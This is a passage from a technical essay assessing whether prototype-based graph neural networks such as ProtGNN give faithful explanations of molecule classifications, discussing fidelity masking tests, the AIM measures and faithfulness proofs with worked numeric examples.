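Even if a prediction depends only on similarities to prototypes, the prototypes may not explain it. The encoder turns the whole molecule into 128 numbers before any comparison takes place, and it can fully separate the classes at that stage. Suppose it maps every mutagenic molecule to one point and every harmless molecule to another. A prototype vector at each point then gives perfect accuracy, but the comparison adds nothing to what the encoder has already computed, and how the encoder tells the molecules apart remains unexplained.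 ProtGNN's cluster cost encourages this arrangement.

### From the vector to the drawing

Right after projection, the prototype vector is the embedding of the drawn subgraph, so premise 2 holds exactly, although later training can make the two differ. While they match, feeding the drawn subgraph to the network gives a similarity to that prototype of 9.21, the highest possible score, and the network will normally assign the subgraph to the prototype's class.

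The guarantee does not extend to molecules that contain the subgraph. In the worked example, attaching one carbon to the nitro group lowers its similarity to the nitro prototype from 9.21 to 0.07. In Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues' terms, a drawn subgraph need not be a prime implicant, because adding the rest of a molecule can change the prediction. A chemist who finds a drawn subgraph in a new molecule therefore can't conclude that this prototype contributed to the prediction.

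### Close embeddings and visible likeness

The best-known evidence against premise 3 comes from images. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested ProtoPNet, the image classifier that ProtGNN's design is based on. They found that deliberately crafted changes to photographs and ordinary JPEG compression artefacts could both mislead its comparisons with prototypes. They conclude that similarity in the embedding space can differ from similarity in the images themselves.

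The crafted changes apply only partly to graphs, because a bond can't be changed by a tiny amount. The compression result is more relevant because it shows that an encoder can respond to features that people ignore.

Graph encoders can also miss features that are obvious to people. Decalin has two six-carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl has two five-carbon rings joined by a bond. Both have ten carbons, and each carbon in one can be paired with a carbon in the other that has the same kinds of neighbours, neighbours of neighbours, and so on. A message-passing network that starts from atom types alone therefore gives the two molecules identical embeddings. If decalin were a prototype, bicyclopentyl would match it perfectly, even though a chemist would see that the rings differ.

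The small network from the worked example makes a worse mistake. With hydrogens left out, as before, its two rounds of message passing and sum pooling give a nitro group exactly the same embedding as a molecule made of a carbon bonded to a nitrogen, two other carbons, and an oxygen that is bonded to another carbon.

| Input | Contains a nitro group? | Embedding | Similarity to the nitro prototype |
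|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro group alone | Yes | (7, 10) | 9.21 |
| Carbon bonded to a nitro group | Yes | (10, 12) | 0.07 |
| The molecule just described | No | (7, 10) | 9.21 |

A trained encoder that outputs 128 numbers would seldom produce such an exact coincidence, but a high score requires only closeness. In training, the cluster cost pulls every mutagenic molecule towards some mutagenic prototype, whatever the molecule's structure. With five prototypes per class, nitro compounds and amino compounds could settle near different ones, but no term in the loss requires it. The more training brings dissimilar members of a class together, the less true premise 3 becomes.

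### Switching prototypes off

To test whether prototypes work as explanations of a class, Liu and colleagues masked some of the similarity scores passed to the last layers. Masking the patterns in the input graphs instead would have required finding each pattern in every graph, an NP-hard matching problem.

They first ranked the prototypes by how much their weights differ between classes, then selected a set S* from the top of the ranking. The score is

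$$ \text{Fidelity}_\Delta = \text{Fidelity+} - \text{Fidelity−}$$

Here the network predicts either without the similarity scores for S* or with only those scores, and the probabilities are for the true class instead of the predicted one. A high difference means that the selected prototypes largely determine the prediction and the others have little effect.

The table gives the results at a sparsity of 0.5, where S* is half of the prototypes, or half of the subgraphs for GraphOracle. Each cell shows Fidelity+, Fidelity−, and their difference, in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

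| Dataset | ProtGNN | PGIB | GraphOracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 3.89 / 3.40 / 0.50 | −0.34 / 21.53 / −21.87 | 32.80 / 0.06 / 32.74 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.01 / 0.09 / −0.07 | 4.10 / 14.26 / −10.17 | 20.91 / 0.00 / 20.91 |
| BACE | 12.75 / 8.48 / 4.28 | 5.52 / 1.64 / 3.88 | 26.22 / 0.01 / 26.21 |
| BA-2Motifs | 7.67 / 12.27 / −4.60 | −0.17 / 1.12 / −1.29 | 26.62 / 0.14 / 26.47 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that neither ProtGNN nor PGIB gives faithful explanations of a class. The evidence against PGIB is strong on MUTAG. Removing half of its prototypes causes no drop, while keeping only some of them causes a drop of about 21.5 points, whether half or a quarter are kept. One would expect this if the prediction came from the subgraph's embedding and bypassed the prototypes. PGIB's result on BA-2Motifs is worthless, however, because the network was only 54 per cent accurate there and had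 little behaviour to explain.

### Why ProtGNN's low scores are ambiguous

ProtGNN has no such bypass. If we masked all ten similarity scores, its output would be the same for every molecule. Its low scores must therefore have another cause, possibly that the prototypes duplicate each other.

Suppose the five prototypes in each class are nearly identical. For one molecule, each mutagenic prototype contributes 3 points and each harmless prototype contributes 1. The totals are 15 and 5, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−10) = 0.99995 for "mutagenic". Masking half of the points in each class leaves 7.5 and 2.5, and the probability is still 0.993, so Fidelity+ is less than one percentage point. Because the remaining half nearly matches the masked half, Fidelity− is equally small, and the difference between the two scores is zero even though the prediction depends entirely on prototypes.

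If the mask instead removed all five mutagenic prototypes, the totals would be 0 and 5, and the probability would fall to 0.007. But Liu and colleagues' ranking is unlikely to select such a set. Unless training changes ProtGNN's starting weights a great deal, all ten prototypes differ between classes by about the same amount, so their order is close to arbitrary. Five prototypes chosen at random would all come from one class less than 1% of the time. Masking one class at a time would be a better test.

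The same difficulty affects explanations made of edges. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues consider a classifier that accepts any graph with at least one edge. In a graph with several edges, any one of them is enough for the prediction, but none is necessary, because the others remain if it is deleted. They prove that an explanation can score above zero on necessity only if it overlaps with every prime implicant, which here means including every edge. Similarly, if any one of five prototypes is enough, a mask has to remove all five to have much effect.

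There is some evidence that the prototypes duplicate one another. Zhang and colleagues added the diversity term because they noticed during development that some prototypes ended up very close together. On Mutagenicity, ProtGNN lost only 0.10 points when it kept a quarter of its prototypes, or two or three out of ten.

Scores could also be near zero in the opposite situation, where a molecule is far from every prototype. Suppose its squared distance is 100 from the prototypes of its own class and 200 from the others. Each similarity is then about 0.010 or 0.005, and the probability of the correct class is 0.506. Masking half of the prototypes in each class lowers it to 0.503. The network still classifies the molecule correctly, but only because the molecule is slightly more similar to the prototypes of its own class. ProtGNN's cluster and separation costs would not prevent this, because with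 their published weights they cancel out at these distances (0.10 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 0), although the cross-entropy would penalise such an uncertain prediction. None of the drawings resembles the molecule in any useful sense here, whereas with near-copies a single prototype can stand for all five. The fidelity scores don't distinguish the two cases, but a list of typical similarities would.

Neither account fits ProtGNN's results on BACE and BA-2Motifs, where masking half of the prototypes lowered the probability noticeably. On BA-2Motifs, masking the half with the most one-sided weights lowered it less than masking the other half. This is evidence against using the weights, which are part of ProtGNN's global explanation, to judge which prototypes matter.

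GraphOracle scores much better, but the comparison is uneven. Liu and colleagues tuned only GraphOracle, partly for explainability, and it has far more features to mask (about 100 subgraphs on MUTAG). On MUTAG, its Fidelity+ fell only from 32.80 to 32.38 when the share of subgraphs selected dropped from a half to a quarter, so many of the subgraphs in the top half contribute almost nothing.

Even a perfect score would support only premise 1, because masking a similarity score doesn't test whether the drawing beside it is apt. The drawings raise doubts. Among ProtGNN's four most heavily weighted prototypes for each class of BA-2Motifs, one contained the house along with irrelevant nodes, and none showed the five-node cycle. Yet ProtGNN classified 99.6 per cent of the test graphs correctly. It may have learned to recognise the house and to treat "cycle" as the default class. If so, no drawing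 could show what the cycle graphs have in common for the network.

### Ten measures at once

Proszewska and Siddharth designed AIM, a set of ten measures, to compare explanations across different networks. Two of the measures score how well an explanation agrees with the planted or known motif. For a local explanation, the score is the overlap between its nodes and the motif's nodes. For a global explanation, they find the prototype or filter that needs the fewest edits to become the motif, then convert that edit distance to a score where 1 is a perfect match.

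Each cell in the table gives the local score, then the global score. GKNN, KerGNN and XGKN are graph kernel networks.

| Network | BA-2Motifs | BAMultiShapes | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.51 / none | 0.21 / none | 0.78 / none |
| Graph attention network | 0.26 / none | 0.17 / none | 0.73 / none |
| ProtGNN | 0.33 / 0.76 | 0.22 / 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.75 |
| GKNN | 0.49 / 0.80 | 0.17 / 0.83 | 0.80 / 0.77 |
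| KerGNN | 0.33 / 0.68 | 0.10 / 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.80 |
| XGKN | 0.50 / 0.77 | 0.31 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.81 |

On BA-2Motifs, ProtGNN classified every test graph correctly, but its local explanations matched the motif less well than those of a GIN with a post-hoc explainer. A score of 0.33 corresponds to a five-node explanation with only half of its nodes in the motif, and marking the whole graph would score about 0.20. Building prototypes into the network evidently did not make its local explanations more accurate than post-hoc explanations of an ordinary network.

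But these scores depend heavily on the choice of local explainer. The table's figures for ProtGNN come from a general-purpose method that estimates Shapley values by sampling. Proszewska and Siddharth also tried a method that uses ProtGNN's own matched subgraphs. Its scores were almost the same, at 0.33 on BA-2Motifs and 0.64 on MUTAG, but it took 47 seconds on BA-2Motifs instead of 3.6. GNNExplainer scored 0.76 for ProtGNN on MUTAG, about the same as it did for the GIN, but only 0.18 on BA-2Motifs. ProtGNN's apparent weakness on MUTAG may therefore come from using one explainer for both datasets.

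The choice of explainer matters even more for XGKN. Its local score of 0.50 on BA-2Motifs comes from a Shapley-based explainer that Proszewska and Siddharth built for kernel networks. General-purpose explainers scored between 0.10 and 0.16 on the same network, which is lower than the score for marking the whole graph. XGKN also did better than ProtGNN on the other two datasets, but much of its lead may be due to its dedicated explainer.

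The global scores are closer together and harder to interpret. ProtGNN is slightly ahead of XGKN on BAMultiShapes and behind it on MUTAG. Because the measure uses only the prototype nearest to each motif, a network can score well even if its other prototypes are irrelevant. The comparison also lacks a score for randomly chosen subgraphs, so it is hard to say whether a score of 0.76 is good.

Three other measures directly test whether the prototypes matter. For two of them, Proszewska and Siddharth altered the prototypes or filters and checked whether the local explanations changed too. In one, they gave each node random features from the dataset with a probability of one half, and in the other they added or removed each possible edge with the same probability. If the local explanations came from comparisons with the prototypes, such drastic changes should have had a large effect, but they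 had little. This suggests that the networks don't use the prototypes or filters as intended.

One possible reason is that the encoder largely determines which nodes matter. A node is important if removing it moves the graph's embedding far, and this distance is the same whatever the prototypes are. The prototypes affect only whether the move brings the graph closer to a class or further from it. The measure may also understate the changes. Two explanations that each cover a random 80 per cent of a graph's nodes overlap by about 0.67, so high overlap is meaningful only for small explanations.

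The third measure is redundancy, the average absolute correlation between the scores that different prototypes give to the same graphs. Proszewska and Siddharth found considerable redundancy, which supports the view that ProtGNN's low masking scores come from duplicates. But some redundancy is inevitable in a two-class ProtGNN. Training brings each graph close to prototypes of its own class and moves it away from the others, so the scores for the two classes tend to move in opposite directions, which the measure also counts as redundancy. High redundancy still means that the ten scores contain little more information than how strongly the network predicts that the molecule is mutagenic, so showing five drawings per class wrongly suggests five separate reasons.

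ProtGNN did better than the existing kernel networks on sufficiency and necessity. To measure sufficiency, Proszewska and Siddharth kept the explanation, kept each remaining node with a probability of one half, and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. To measure necessity, they removed the explanation instead and checked whether the prediction changed. If a network does well on these measures but its explanations match the planted motif poorly, it may be using other evidence. ProtGNN's explanations were less stable under small changes to the input, probably because it samples subgraphs.

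### Faithfulness depends on how it is measured

The masking test and AIM give different impressions of ProtGNN partly because they change different things. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) show in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that this is a general problem. They divide existing measures into sufficiency measures, which alter the graph outside the explanation, and necessity measures, which alter the explanation. Measures also differ in which alterations they permit and how they score a change in the output.

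They prove that these choices can make an arbitrarily large difference, so an explanation can be almost perfectly faithful by one measure and almost completely unfaithful by another. In an experiment with three self-explaining networks, they scored sufficiency in two ways. The first method either replaced the rest of the graph with the corresponding part of another graph or removed random edges from it, while the second only removed edges. On familiar data, LECI ranked highest under the first method, with 81 to GSAT's 78, but GSAT ranked highest under the second with 84, followed by LECI with 82. These gaps are about as large as the variation between runs, so the proof is better evidence than the experiment that these choices matter.

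Some measures also fail to penalize irrelevant edges in an explanation. If a prediction depends on one bond, Fidelity+ gives the same score to an explanation that contains only this bond and one that also contains 20 irrelevant bonds, because it deletes the whole explanation in both cases. Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of the explanation's edges instead, so the important bond is less likely to be deleted when the explanation is larger. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30 per cent of edges to the top 90 per cent, their necessity score fell from 54 to 34. The version of Fidelity+ that deletes random edges of the explanation rose from 18 to 21.

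These results also apply to prototype networks because they concern the measures, regardless of which network produced the explanation. Anyone who claims that ProtGNN is faithful or unfaithful therefore needs to specify what was altered and how the effect was scored. Liu and colleagues altered similarity scores, while Proszewska and Siddharth altered graphs and prototypes, so neither result settles the question the other study tested.

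### Accurate networks with irrelevant explanations

In the red-and-blue task, ordinary training led accurate networks to highlight irrelevant green and violet nodes. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues also produced such explanations deliberately by adding a term to the training loss that rewarded a network for highlighting nodes they chose. They trained GSAT to highlight background pixels in images of handwritten digits. Its accuracy fell only from 94.7 to 93.8 per cent, and its explanations matched the chosen pixels almost perfectly.

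In another experiment, they trained networks to give the explanations people expect while also relying on attributes those explanations left out. Zhang and colleagues support ProtGNN's explanations with examples that look chemically sensible. Such examples are weak evidence if a network can learn to produce them while also using information they don't show.

Standard measures often failed to reject the fabricated explanations. On molecules, Fidelity+ rejected only 4 or 5 per cent of them. On the red-and-blue task, Fidelity− rejected between 12 and 32 per cent, depending on the network. A test that puts back different portions of the rest of the graph rejected at least 94 per cent on molecules and about 48 per cent on the red-and-blue task.

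Azzolin, Teso and colleagues prove that training can favour irrelevant explanations in GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN. They list prototype networks as alternative designs outside their focus. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues give a related proof that training GISST, GSAT, LRI and GMT favours the smallest subgraph with the right prediction. Neither proof applies to ProtGNN, which has a different loss and no module that selects a subgraph.

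ProtGNN+ also selects subgraphs, but its design makes this failure harder. Suppose its prototype for the positive class were a violet node and its prototype for the negative class a green one. The sampler searches for the best match to every prototype, and every graph contains both colours, so both prototypes would match perfectly and the predicted probability would always be 0.5. For its selection to reveal the class, the sampler would have to miss the violet node in negative graphs, which its loss penalises. The encoder could still distort the selection, because the sampler uses its node embeddings and the cross-entropy trains it to separate the classes.

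In plain ProtGNN, the corresponding risk comes from projection. An encoder might check only whether blue nodes outnumber red ones and map every graph to one of two points. Any subgraph with more blue nodes than red ones would then be at distance zero from the positive prototype. The search might return three blue nodes, a green node and a violet node, and a reader could wrongly conclude that green or violet matters. This is less misleading than a lone green node, because every subgraph the search could return has more blue nodes than red ones. But a reader could not tell from one such subgraph that the count matters, and might not be able to tell from several.

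### What lies behind a highlighted part

A further question about the local half of ProtGNN's explanation is how much of the input affects a similarity score. *Reconsidering Faithfulness* calls an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. The paper proves that if a GNN gives different embeddings to different graphs, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's classification is the whole graph. Nearly the same is true of plain ProtGNN with such an encoder, because changing any atom changes the embedding and so almost always changes the distances to the prototypes. An encoder therefore either merges graphs that people consider different, which undermines premise 3, or is sensitive to every atom, in which case no smaller part can be highlighted as the complete reason.

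This result need not hold for a network whose classifier receives only the selected part. ProtGNN+ comes close to meeting this condition because it encodes the selected part by itself. But its edge weights lie between 0 and 1, so edges outside the selected part can still carry weak messages. Also, Zhang and colleagues define the selected part by its edges alone, so unless the program also removes the other atoms, they remain as isolated nodes and contribute to the pooled embedding. In the worked example, one isolated oxygen atom would change the embedding of a selected nitro group from (7, 10) to (7, 11) and lower its similarity to the nitro prototype from 9.21 to 0.69, although the highlighting would still show only the nitro group.

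Azzolin and colleagues tried to prevent such leaks in other self-explaining networks. Pooling only over the explanation improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases and left it unchanged in 4. Setting the weights of irrelevant edges to exactly zero helped one network but reduced GSAT's accuracy on a synthetic task from 92 to 53 per cent.

An explanation can also be self-inconsistent, meaning that the network highlights something different when given only the part it highlighted before. This could happen in ProtGNN+ because its sampler computes edge weights from node embeddings, which depend on each node's surroundings. In the four-atom fragment, the nitrogen's embedding is (4, 4), but it becomes (3, 4) when the network is given only the nitro group, and the sampler may then drop one of the bonds. Azzolin and colleagues point out that in self-explaining networks generally, a change elsewhere in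 the graph can lead the selector to choose a different part, which can change the prediction. The part highlighted originally was then not sufficient for the prediction, even though the classifier used nothing else.

AIM includes a related measure that compares explanations of the same graph under different conditions, such as different random starting points. ProtGNN and the existing kernel networks all scored low on it, especially on real data. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between training runs, but the variation still means that a set of prototypes describes one trained network rather than the dataset.

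### Testing the drawings themselves

A more direct test of premises 2 and 3 would follow the House-X experiment in *GNNInterpreter*. One could attach a drawn subgraph to many graphs of another class and record how the prediction and each graph's similarity to the subgraph's prototype change. Attaching other subgraphs of the same size would provide a baseline. One could then search for graphs that score above, say, 4.61 for the prototype without containing the subgraph, as the molecule with no nitro group does in the worked example. If such graphs were common, the drawing would not reliably show what the prototype matches.

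The test could also involve people, who would see the drawings and the class weights and then predict how the network classifies new molecules, including some that it misclassifies. A control group would see only typical molecules from each class. If the first group predicted no better than the control group, they would have learned about the dataset from the drawings, but little about the network.
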